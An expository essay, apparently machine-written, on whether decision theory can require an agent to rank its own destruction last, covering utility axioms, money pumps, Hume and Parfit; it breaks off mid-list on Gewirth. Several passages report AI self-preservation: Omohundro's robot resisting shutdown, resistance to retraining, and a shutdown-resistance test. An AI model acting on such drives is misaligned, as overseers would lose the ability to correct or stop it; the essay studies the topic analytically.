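# Can a decision-theoretic agent be required to rank its own destruction or incapacity as its worst outcome?

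## What does it mean for destruction to be an agent's worst case?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The theory describes an agent by its preferences, meaning how it ranks the possible results of its actions and the gambles over those results. Many people would rank their own death near the bottom, and many could also name something they would rank lower, such as the death of a child. The question is whether anything could force an agent, human or artificial, to rank its own destruction last.

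Much of the interest in this question comes from research on artificial intelligence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on how to expect almost any sufficiently powerful AI system to behave, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so by its own standards any action that lets people turn it off has "very, very low utility", and Omohundro expected it to act strongly to stop them. If capable agents in general behave this way, people can't rely on being able to turn them off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, traces how this worry entered the debate over AI risk as the reply to people who think we could simply shut down a system that misbehaves.

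Other researchers see an advantage in an agent that ranks nothing below destruction. *Hyperexistential separation*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, recommends that early advanced systems contain no description of anything people would consider worse than death. One reason is that the most effective threat an extortionist can make against an agent is the outcome it ranks lowest. The article is about human death, but the same reasoning applies to the agent's own destruction. If an agent ranked nothing below that, an extortionist would have nothing worse to threaten it with.

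### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, including what happens in the world after the agent is gone. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* count a description as complete if it settles everything the agent cares about. For an agent that cares about a factory, "the agent survives" is not an outcome, because it leaves open what happens to the factory.

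A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. An agent strictly prefers one lottery to another if it ranks the first higher, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a lottery's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, then some utility function matches them exactly, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers represent whatever moves the agent to act, which need not be pleasure or self-interest.

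Suppose a software agent manages a paperclip factory and cares only about how many paperclips the world ends up with. The factory can run without the agent, but slightly less efficiently.

| Outcome | Utility | Utility doubled, plus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent intact, factory running | 10 | 25 |
| Agent destroyed, factory running | 8 | 21 |
| Agent intact, factory gone | 1 | 7 |
| Agent destroyed, factory gone | 0 | 5 |

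A fire breaks out, and the agent can protect either the factory floor or the server room that houses the agent. The agent assigns utility 10 to both surviving, 8 to only the factory surviving, and 1 to only itself surviving. Protecting the floor saves the factory for certain and gives the agent an even chance of surviving, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Protecting the server room saves the agent for certain and gives the factory an even chance, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. So the agent protects the floor.

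The right-hand column leads to the same choice, with 23 against 16. If we multiply every utility by a positive number *a* and add a constant *b*, an expected utility of *E* becomes *aE* + *b*, because the probabilities add up to one, so the option that was ahead stays ahead. Conversely, any two utility functions for the same preferences over lotteries differ only by such a rescaling, as Li (2025) shows in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility to temperature, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but the weather is the same whichever we use.

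So the number assigned to destruction has no meaning on its own. Subtracting 8 from every entry in the middle column changes "destroyed, factory running" to 0 and "intact, factory gone" to −7, but the numbers still describe the same agent. Health economists use a scale that illustrates this, the quality-adjusted life year. As the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes it, a year of healthy life gets 1, death gets 0, and conditions that people consider worse than death can get negative numbers. Even the use of death as the reference point is disputed. *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*, a review of one method for scoring health states, reports the argument that no theory requires "dead" to be 0. The studies it covers most often gave 0 to the worst imaginable state of health instead.

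### Destruction covers many outcomes

"The agent is destroyed" fails the test for being an outcome, because the world goes on afterwards and the agent may care how. The table contains two outcomes in which the agent is destroyed, and one of them is second from the top. The description lacks what *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls uniform utility, which a description has if the agent does not care in which way it comes true. Being in pain has uniform utility for someone whose only concern is to avoid pain. Once that person also wants admiration, the painful possibilities split into better ones (in pain and admired) and worse ones. Destruction also splits into better and worse possibilities for any agent that cares about something that could outlast it.

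We can work out how the agent values destruction overall with a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discovered in the 1960s. The value of a description is the average utility of the different ways it could come true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is, supposing that the description is true. Say the paperclip agent thinks the factory has a 75% chance of lasting whether or not the agent does. Then destruction is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6 and staying intact is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, so the agent would rather stay intact. Now suppose it learns that its own overheating servers are the main fire hazard, and that with the servers in place the factory has only a 20% chance of lasting. Destruction is still worth 6, but staying intact is now worth only 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so the agent would rather be destroyed, even though the utilities in the table haven't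 changed.

Preferring survival on average, given what the agent happens to believe, is therefore a fairly weak condition. Ranking destruction last is far more demanding, since every outcome in which the agent is destroyed has to fall below every outcome in which it survives. The paperclip agent would have to prefer surviving with its factory burned down to being destroyed with the factory at full output, and an agent that cares only about paperclips has no reason to. Preferring one's own destruction to some ways of surviving is not unusual. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two hypothetical AI systems with the same goals, where the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the more capable one to pursue them.

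### Ties, and rankings with no bottom

Destruction is strictly worst for an agent if every outcome in which it is destroyed has lower utility than every outcome in which it survives. The agent can still prefer some outcomes in which it is destroyed to others, such as those in which the factory keeps running. Destruction is jointly worst if no outcome in which the agent survives ranks below one in which it is destroyed, but at least one outcome of each kind are tied.

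Destruction can easily tie with other outcomes for worst. If we change the paperclip agent so that it counts only the clips it makes itself from now on, destruction scores zero, but so does a long existence with no material to make clips from. The agent is indifferent between the two. The same is true of Omohundro's chess robot if it counts only wins, because it wins no more games with the power on and no opponents than with the power off. If the robot also loses a point for each defeat, destruction is no longer its worst outcome, because an endless losing streak scores lower than being unplugged.

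Ranking an outcome last also doesn't determine how far below the others it lies. Suppose every outcome in which the agent is destroyed has utility 0, a ruined factory with the agent intact has 1, and a running factory with the agent intact has 10. Destruction is strictly worst, but the agent still prefers a gamble with an 80% chance of the running factory and a 20% chance of destruction to the certainty of the ruined factory, because the gamble has an expected utility of 8 and the ruined factory has 1. Making an agent refuse every risk of destruction therefore requires more than ranking destruction last.

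A ranking of finitely many outcomes always has a worst one, possibly tied with others, and Li uses this fact as the first step in constructing the utility function. If there are infinitely many outcomes, there may be no worst one. Suppose an agent loses one unit of utility for each person harmed, with no upper limit on the number of people. Whatever utility we assign to its destruction, harm to enough people is worse. Philosophers disagree about whether utility can be unbounded like this, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* leaves the question open.

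*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) proves that a worst outcome can always be added to a coherent preference relation without introducing any preferences beyond those that follow from the paper's axioms and from the new outcome's being worst. This minimal extension is never Archimedean, which means, roughly, that it does not keep the new outcome on a common scale with the old ones, where a small enough chance of it could be worth taking. Putting a finite figure on how bad the outcome is therefore takes a further commitment beyond ranking it worst.

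### Destruction, incapacity and shutdown

Destruction means the permanent end of the agent, after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death this way for agents that repeatedly act and then receive an observation and a reward.

Incapacity is a state in which the agent still exists but its actions change nothing. It can have the same value as destruction. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises total reward, death has exactly the same value as being stuck forever in a state that gives zero reward whatever the agent does. For an agent that values outcomes in the outside world, destruction and incapacity may differ greatly in value or not at all. The original paperclip agent loses little by being locked out of the controls if the factory keeps running smoothly.

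Shutdown means that others switch the agent off, whether or not they could restart it. A pause for repairs is therefore a shutdown, and it might well serve the agent's goals. *SurvAIval* (2026), a test of self-preservation in AI agents, counts resistance to shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Restriction amounts to incapacity if it is severe enough. Retraining can leave a system running with different aims, and an agent may rank that outcome for different reasons than it ranks its own destruction. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects the chess robot to resist people who want it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

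Software complicates the question because it can exist in many copies. Omohundro notes that losing one copy matters less when others are running, though each copy would usually still try to preserve itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Bostrom (2012) adds in *The Superintelligent Will* that the survival of a particular physical object need not matter much to an agent that can duplicate itself. Depending on what we count as the agent, deleting one copy among thousands may therefore fall well short of destroying it.

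Bostrom also separates two reasons for avoiding destruction. An agent may place final value on its survival, wanting to survive for its own sake, as humans often seem to. Or it may value survival only instrumentally, because survival helps it get something else it wants. The paperclip agent has only an instrumental reason. Its survival scores 10 and its destruction 8 because the factory makes more clips under its management. If a replacement could manage the factory equally well, both outcomes would score 10. An agent that placed final value on survival would still score its destruction lower. The two kinds of agent can behave identically for a long time, so we cannot infer from an agent's resistance to shutdown where it ranks destruction, let alone that it ranks destruction last.

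### Three senses of "required"

The claim that an agent *must* rank its destruction last could mean that ranking anything lower is irrational, as it is irrational to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. Standard decision theory probably contains no such rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate. Similarly, LessWrong's explainer *Utility function* says that expected utility theory does not require chocolate ice cream to have more utility than vanilla. David Hume went further in the eighteenth century, holding that it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. A richer theory of rationality might rule this out, but it would need an argument about what is worth wanting.

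The claim could instead be about the mathematics of a particular agent. The way an agent calculates value may make destruction its worst outcome, whether or not anyone intended that. The agents that Martin and colleagues study collect no reward after death, so death is worth zero to them. Nothing can score lower than death if rewards are never negative, but if rewards are always negative, death scores higher than any future in which the agent survives. Shifting the reward scale should not change an agent's choices, as with the two columns of the table, but here it can, because death stays at zero while the values of other outcomes shift. A requirement of this kind applies only to agents built this way.

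Finally, a designer might impose the ranking by writing it into the utility function or by training the agent until it behaves accordingly. *Foundations of Computational Agents* calls this utility engineering, which means designing utilities and rewards so that the resulting behaviour has desirable properties. The designers don't need an argument about rationality. They only need to choose the ranking and have the skill to implement it. Implementing it may be difficult because, according to the textbook, when designers cannot directly measure what they care about, an agent that optimises a substitute measurement may not optimise what they wanted.

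## Do the coherence theorems say which outcome must come last?

The coherence theorems allow an agent to rank outcomes in any order, so they don't make it irrational to rank something below its own destruction. Decision theory's standards of rationality concern how preferences fit together, and a coherence theorem links such standards, or the avoidance of sure losses, to maximising expected utility. AI researchers have used these theorems to argue that advanced systems will have utility functions, and some have gone on to infer that such systems will resist being switched off.

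### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known result in 1944. It concerns an agent with preferences over lotteries. Below, X, Y and Z stand for any lotteries, including those that give a single outcome for certain. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
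- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and it prefers having Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance *p* of Y, with Z otherwise. This holds for every Z and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

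By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, takes "an AI system maximises expected utility" to mean only that the system acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

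The proof uses a worst outcome to assign utilities, but it takes whichever outcome the agent already ranks last. With finitely many outcomes, we give the agent's best outcome utility 1 and its worst outcome utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with a chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a half-built factory and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, the half-built factory gets utility 0.8.

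Continuity even limits how strongly the agent can prefer to avoid its own destruction. If it ranks a full factory above a half-built one, and a half-built one above its own destruction, then there must be some chance of destruction, perhaps one in a trillion, that it would accept to get the full factory instead of the half-built one.

### Six rankings of three outcomes

Suppose an agent could achieve its goal, be destroyed, or be captured by people who turn it against its goal, and suppose each description covers everything the agent cares about. Without ties, there are six ways to rank these outcomes. The axioms allow all six, because we can represent each ranking by giving its best, middle and worst outcomes utilities of 1, ½ and 0.

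| Ranking, best to worst | Achieved | Destroyed | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved, destroyed, captured | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Achieved, captured, destroyed | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Destroyed, achieved, captured | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Destroyed, captured, achieved | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Captured, achieved, destroyed | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Captured, destroyed, achieved | 0 | ½ | 1 |

An agent that maximises expected utility using the utilities in any row of this table satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because expected utilities are numbers, which are ordered. They are continuous because a gamble between the outcomes worth 1 and 0 can be slightly better or slightly worse than the outcome worth ½. They satisfy independence because mixing X and Y with the same Z multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by *p*, which can't reverse their order.

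Only two of the six rankings put destruction last. The agent in the top row would rather be destroyed than captured, which makes sense if it cares about its goal, because a captured agent actively harms that goal. It would choose a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of capture over certain destruction, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 and the utility of destruction is ½. It would refuse the gamble if the chances were reversed. The middle outcome's utility could be any number between 0 and 1, so each row represents infinitely many coherent agents.

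Destruction is last in 1/*n* of the strict rankings of *n* outcomes, since each outcome is last equally often. If we allow ties, three outcomes have 13 possible rankings, and destruction is strictly worst in three of these and jointly worst in another three. The share falls further when several outcomes involve destruction, since all of them have to be at the bottom. The paperclip agent had four possible outcomes, two of which involved its destruction, and 4 of the 24 strict rankings put both of those below the other two. These figures count the rankings the axioms permit and don't measure how likely a real agent is to have a particular one.

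*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the same point using pizza toppings. There are at least six consistent ways to rank onions, pineapple and mushrooms, and logic doesn't require any particular one.

### The relabelling argument

The general reason is that the axioms refer only to preferences, probabilities and mixtures of lotteries, not to particular outcomes, and they apply to every lottery alike. So if we swap the labels on a coherent agent's outcomes, we get another coherent agent.

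Let π be any reshuffling of the outcomes, and let π(X) be the lottery X with each prize *o* replaced by π(*o*) and the probabilities unchanged. Define a new agent that prefers X to Y exactly when the old agent prefers π(X) to π(Y). If the new agent violated an axiom for some lotteries X, Y and Z, the old agent would violate the same axiom for π(X), π(Y) and π(Z). The old agent is coherent, so the new one is too. If the old agent gives an outcome *o* the utility *u*(*o*), the new one gives it *u*(π(*o*)).

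The axioms alone don't imply that destruction must come last. If we take a coherent agent that ranks it last and swap "destroyed" with the outcome that agent ranks first, the new agent satisfies every axiom and ranks destruction first. Any derivation of the claim from the axioms must therefore contain a mistake or an extra premise. Only features that survive every relabelling of the outcomes can follow from the axioms alone. For example, some outcome must come last if there are finitely many, but which one depends on the labels.

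The argument doesn't show that all the relabelled agents are equally easy to build, or that training is equally likely to produce them. It also doesn't rule out a proof from stronger premises, but at least one of those premises has to distinguish destruction from other outcomes, such as the premise that the agent collects no reward after it is destroyed or that it can't reach its goal without existing.

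### What a money pump punishes

Philosophers often defend the axioms of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments. Such an argument is meant to show that an otherwise rational agent that violates an axiom would, in some situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*).

Suppose an agent prefers achieving its goal to capture, capture to destruction, and destruction to achieving its goal. A trader sells tickets that determine which of the three will happen at the end of the month, so the agent can still trade until then. The agent also cares a little about how many paperclips exist, whatever happens to it. It starts with the "achieved" ticket. The trader offers to swap this for "destroyed", and the agent accepts because it prefers destruction. It then accepts a swap from "destroyed"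 to "captured". Finally, the trader offers "achieved" in exchange for "captured" and one paperclip, and the agent accepts. It now has its original ticket and one fewer paperclip, and the trader can begin again.

This simple pump fails if the agent knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. At the third offer, it would give up a paperclip to get "achieved" back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with "achieved" minus a paperclip, while refusing would leave it with "destroyed", which it prefers. So it accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps its paperclip.

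A different series of offers works even on an agent that looks ahead. The trader first offers to stop trading for one paperclip, which would leave the agent with its "achieved" ticket. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap the ticket for "captured" and then stop trading. If it refuses again, the trader offers "destroyed". An agent that refused all three offers would keep "achieved" for free. But this agent knows that it would accept "destroyed" at the last offer, so at the second it would be choosing between "captured" and "destroyed", and would take "captured". At the first offer it is therefore choosing between "achieved" minus a paperclip and "captured", and it pays the paperclip. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump, and shows that a longer version can extract more than a million dollars for something the agent already had.

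Now suppose the trader meets an agent that likes destruction. It ranks destruction first, achieving its goal second and capture last, with utilities 1, ½ and 0. At the last offer it would take "destroyed". Knowing this, it would refuse "captured" at the second offer, and it refuses to pay at the first. It ends up with its favourite outcome without losing any paperclips.

Other offers would fail as well. An agent that looks ahead and maximises expected utility picks the plan it values most among those open to it, so it never pays for "achieved" when it could keep "achieved" for free. A money pump requires the agent to pay and get nothing in return. The agent might give up all its paperclips in exchange for being destroyed, but that would not be a money pump, because the agent would get something it wants more than the paperclips.

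If an agent ranks destruction last, coherence does restrict how it can treat the risk of destruction. Yudkowsky describes a pump based on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices in which people give extra weight to certainty. We can adapt it by replacing "no money" with destruction. Suppose an agent prefers a modest factory for certain to a 90% chance of a large factory and a 10% chance of destruction. Suppose it also prefers a 45% chance of the large factory to a 50% chance of the modest one, with destruction otherwise in both cases. If destruction has utility 0, the first preference implies that the modest factory is worth more than 0.9 times as much as the large one, and the second implies that it is worth less than that. No utility function fits both preferences, which together violate the independence axiom.

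To exploit this, the trader announces a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the agent will be destroyed. If it lands tails, the agent will get whichever option a switch is set to, either the certain modest factory or the 90% gamble on the large one. The switch starts on the modest factory. Before the flip, the agent pays a paperclip to change the switch, because it prefers a 45% chance of the large factory to a 50% chance of the modest one. If the coin lands tails, the agent pays another paperclip to change the switch back, because the modest factory is now certain. An agent that foresaw this could decline the first payment, but Gustafsson argues that there are also compelling pumps against violations of independence. So a coherent agent can rank destruction last, but it can't give extra weight to being certain to survive.

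### Savage, Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Other results that people call coherence theorems don't determine which outcome must come last either. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, instead of assuming that the agent is told the probabilities. Savage's axioms require the agent to prefer some outcome to another, but they don't name any particular outcomes.

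Dutch book arguments concern an agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Suppose our agent makes the same mistake about itself, giving 60% to being destroyed tomorrow and 70% to surviving. It would pay 60 paperclips for a ticket worth 100 if it is destroyed, and 70 for a ticket worth 100 if it survives. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so it spends 130 paperclips to get 100 back. The agent can avoid this loss by making its probabilities add up to one, whether it ranks destruction as its worst outcome or its best.

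Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns policies, meaning rules for choosing actions based on what one observes. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Roughly, the theorem proves that the undominated policies are those that maximise expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances. To apply it, we must specify how good each result is in each circumstance. If we specify that being destroyed is the best result, the undominated policies will include ones that seek it.

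### The dispute over what the theorems show

Yudkowsky argues that all these results support the view that we can describe an agent as having consistent probabilities and utilities if it isn't defeating its own purposes. One example is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If Robert turns down a way to save three lives for $100,000 and spends $1 million on saving one, he could save more people by moving the money. Setting aside complications with large, indivisible expenses, he can avoid such mistakes only by acting as if a life had a consistent price. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't prove that Robert must want to save lives in the first place, and that the theorem "says nothing about which things to value more than others".

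The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the results AI researchers usually cite proves that an agent must act like an expected utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. Money pump arguments do connect the axioms with losses, but they rest on debatable assumptions. Thornley thinks they fail to establish completeness, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

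Bales also rejects the simple argument from exploitation to expected utility, but argues that it fails for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers a full factory to a half-built one and a half-built one to destruction, but won't accept any risk of destruction to get the full factory. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of destruction, another penny to remove a 1% risk, another to remove a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. The agent gets a real reduction in risk for each penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson likewise finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument does succeed for completeness when the aim is to predict how AI systems will behave, but doesn't try to settle the matter.

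Neither Yudkowsky's position nor Thornley's requires an agent to rank any particular outcome last. If Yudkowsky is right that there are good arguments for every axiom, a competent agent has some utility function, and the table shows that its lowest value can belong to any outcome. If Thornley is right, the agent is under fewer constraints, so all of those rankings are still permitted, and it may also have no preference between destruction and some of the alternatives.

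Bales also asks whether learning that an AI system maximises expected utility would be informative, and concludes that working out the system's likely goals is sometimes more useful. I think this is the more important lesson, because two agents can satisfy the same axioms while one protects itself and the other seeks its own destruction.

Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that the coherence theorems don't logically imply goal-directed behaviour, but argues that they still reveal a pressure towards it. Such a pressure would matter for AI safety, since an agent with a stable goal will often have an instrumental reason to survive. But it wouldn't determine which goal the agent ends up with, and whether anything is worse than destruction for the agent depends on that goal.

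### Does coherence presuppose wanting resources?

A money pump works only if the agent minds paying. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a footnote, where he assumes that the agent prefers more money to less. He adds that time would work too, because an effective agent can usually turn time into other things it wants. Similarly, Thornley quotes another writer's claim that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner", meaning that it gives something up for nothing in return.

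If coherence presupposes that an agent wants resources, and resources are whatever gives an agent the capacity to act, then a coherent agent wants to keep that capacity. Destruction and incapacity remove all of it, so perhaps a coherent agent must rank them last after all.

But this capacity, like survival, can have instrumental or final value. If the agent wants the capacity only as a means to its goal, where it ranks losing the capacity depends on the goal and the circumstances, and coherence adds no further constraint.

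If the agent wants capacity for its own sake, then incapacity is bad for it by assumption. Even then, the assumption has to be very strong to put destruction last. An agent that also wants paperclips might accept destruction in exchange for enough of them. If the agent wants only capacity, destruction ties for worst with every other state in which it can do nothing.

A money pump also requires much less than a desire for the capacity to act. Gustafsson requires only that the agent can end up with something slightly worse in a respect it cares about. For an agent that wants to be destroyed as soon as possible, a short delay would be slightly worse. If such an agent had cyclic preferences about how it is destroyed, a trader could make it accept a delay and get nothing in return. The agent could avoid this loss by ranking the methods consistently, while still wanting to be destroyed.

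Giving up every resource is not necessarily wasteful, since an agent that sacrifices itself to save its factory gets a working factory in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that coherence arguments apply only to creatures whose choices might thwart their preferences. The agent must want something for the arguments to apply, but they work equally well whatever it wants.

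### States, histories and what counts as an outcome

How much behaviour the axioms exclude also depends on what we count as an outcome. If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, the agent that trades its way from "achieved" back to "achieved" and loses a paperclip has moved to a state it likes less, so its preferences look incoherent. But if outcomes are whole histories, the agent may value the sequence of trades. Grace compares this to taking a trip and coming home. The traveller has paid an airline and ended up where they started, but nobody would call this a money pump, because the traveller wanted the trip.

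If an outcome can be an entire history, coherence rules out no observed behaviour. AI Impacts points out that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. An agent could be maximising expected utility whether it walked into a furnace or fled from one. The axioms do constrain the agent if we fix the list of outcomes in advance and ask how it would choose among all lotteries over them, but then the relabelling argument applies to that list.

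*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) recounts an example that the philosopher John Broome used to study the same problem. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences go in a circle, yet they seem reasonable. The usual solution is to divide staying at home into two outcomes, one where it is cowardly and one where it isn't. Maurice ranks the cowardly outcome below mountaineering and the other above Rome, which removes the circle.

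Redescribing outcomes in the same way can make any cyclic preferences transitive, so if this is always allowed, transitivity rules out no preferences. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, Herb's preferences become transitive too.

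Dividing outcomes more finely also reduces the share of rankings that put destruction last. With our original three outcomes, a third of the strict rankings do. Splitting each outcome into an early and a late version gives six, two of which involve destruction, and only one in fifteen strict rankings puts both at the bottom. If outcomes are complete histories, an agent that is certain to end someday has no outcome in which it survives, so there is nothing for destruction to rank below. We would have to ask instead how the agent ranks ending sooner or later, or in one way or another.

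Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice might be justified in distinguishing two ways of staying at home because one would be cowardly, but Herb has no such justification for his distinction. Gustafsson adopts a similar principle, which treats outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Filipović objects that it is hard to say what counts as a justification. For example, Maurice might feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one, and it is unclear whether that feeling is enough to justify the distinction. Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required in only some kinds of decision.

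Broome's proposal is a problem for anyone who wants rationality to be purely a matter of consistency. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a moderate follower of Hume as someone who thinks that no single preference is irrational, though some combinations are. If we need to know which differences justify a preference before we can apply transitivity, then this moderate position already relies on judgements about what is reasonable to prefer. Once we allow such judgements, it at least makes sense to look for a rule against preferring anything to survival. But a requirement of indifference can only make two outcomes count as the same, not rank one below the other. To put destruction last, we would need a further claim about what makes an outcome bad.

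## Could a stronger theory of rationality supply the requirement?

The consistency axioms don't determine which outcome an agent must rank worst, because they contain no claims about what is worth wanting. Some philosophers think rationality does include such claims. If a rational agent had to value its own existence or power to act, ranking any outcome below losing either one might be irrational.

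### Hume on what reason can condemn

Hume's remark about choosing his own total ruin is part of an argument that no preference is irrational in itself, which he gives in *Of the influencing motives of the will* in the *Treatise of Human Nature*. A belief is contrary to reason when it misrepresents the world, but a desire doesn't represent anything. Hume compares being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall, which can't be true or false either. We can call a desire unreasonable only when it depends on a mistaken belief about whether something exists or whether some means will achieve an end. Even then the fault lies in the belief, and the desire goes away once the person sees the mistake.

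Suppose someone wants to die because they wrongly believe they will never recover from an illness. Hume can call that desire unreasonable. He can't say the same of someone who would rather die than betray a friend and who is right about all the facts.

Hume also explains why people might think otherwise. He says some desires, such as the love of life, are so calm that we hardly feel them and mistake them for conclusions of reason. So if it seems obvious that nothing could be worse than destruction, that impression may come from instinct rather than reason.

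In *Of Suicide*, Hume argues that ending one's life need not breach any duty to God, to other people or to oneself. This is an ethical argument, but it relies on the claim that age, sickness or misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation". He also describes an arrested conspirator who is threatened with torture and knows he would give up his companions' secret. Like the agent in the last section that would rather be destroyed than captured, this man ranks capture below death because of what he cares about.

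Hume is surely too confident when he adds that our horror of death is too strong for anyone ever to have thrown away a life worth keeping. People in a crisis can badly misjudge what the rest of their lives would be like, and their wish to die is then unreasonable by Hume's own test. But anyone defending a rule that ranks destruction last would have to deny the much weaker claim that a life could ever be worse than annihilation for the person living it.

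### Parfit's irrational preferences

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replies to Hume that we have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A desire can therefore be irrational without resting on a false belief, if its object is in no respect worth desiring. On what Parfit calls the Deliberative Theory, people have most reason to do whatever they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. If such a person still preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, it would be rational for them to set off a doomsday machine. Parfit instead supports a Critical version, on which some desires are irrational however well informed the person is, and others may be rationally required. A requirement that an agent rank its own destruction last would fit such a theory.

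Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference, who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Parfit concludes that he is irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

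Indifference to one's own destruction does not seem irrational in the same way. Parfit objects that the Tuesday man's concern stops at an arbitrary line, and he gives a similar verdict on someone who cares greatly about strangers within a mile of his home and very little about those just beyond it. But he says that a person with no concern for others at all may be deplorable without being irrational. Someone who minded being destroyed on every day except Tuesday would be drawing an arbitrary line, but someone who never minds it draws no line and seems more like the person who cares about nobody else.

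The Tuesday man also suffers for his choice, because when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, discusses her point that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. But an agent indifferent to its destruction has no later self to suffer from the decision or regret it.

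Even if this indifference were irrational, the agent would only have to prefer survival to some extent, and Parfit thinks other desires can rationally outweigh that preference. In his case My Heroic Death, he chooses a painful death that saves several people. Had he refused, he would have felt no remorse, and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. Parfit argues that the choice is rational because wanting to save the others is no less rational than wanting one's own life to go well. He says the same of an artist whose strongest desire is to produce a masterpiece.

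We could rule out such choices by saying that concern for one's own interests is supremely rational, so that it is irrational to care as much about anything else. Parfit rejects this view, and it wouldn't require an agent to rank destruction last anyway. If someone had only agony left to live through, dying would be better for them, and on a theory of self-interest they should prefer it. The Tuesday man is irrational on the principle that pain is to be avoided unless there is a reason to accept it, and that principle also supports preferring death in this case.

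### Gewirth's necessary goods

Alan Gewirth tried to derive requirements of reason without first deciding which desires are worth having. His book *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from an agent with any purpose at all and asks what that agent must accept to avoid contradicting itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument from the agent's point of view, roughly as follows:

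1. I act, by my own choice, for some purpose.
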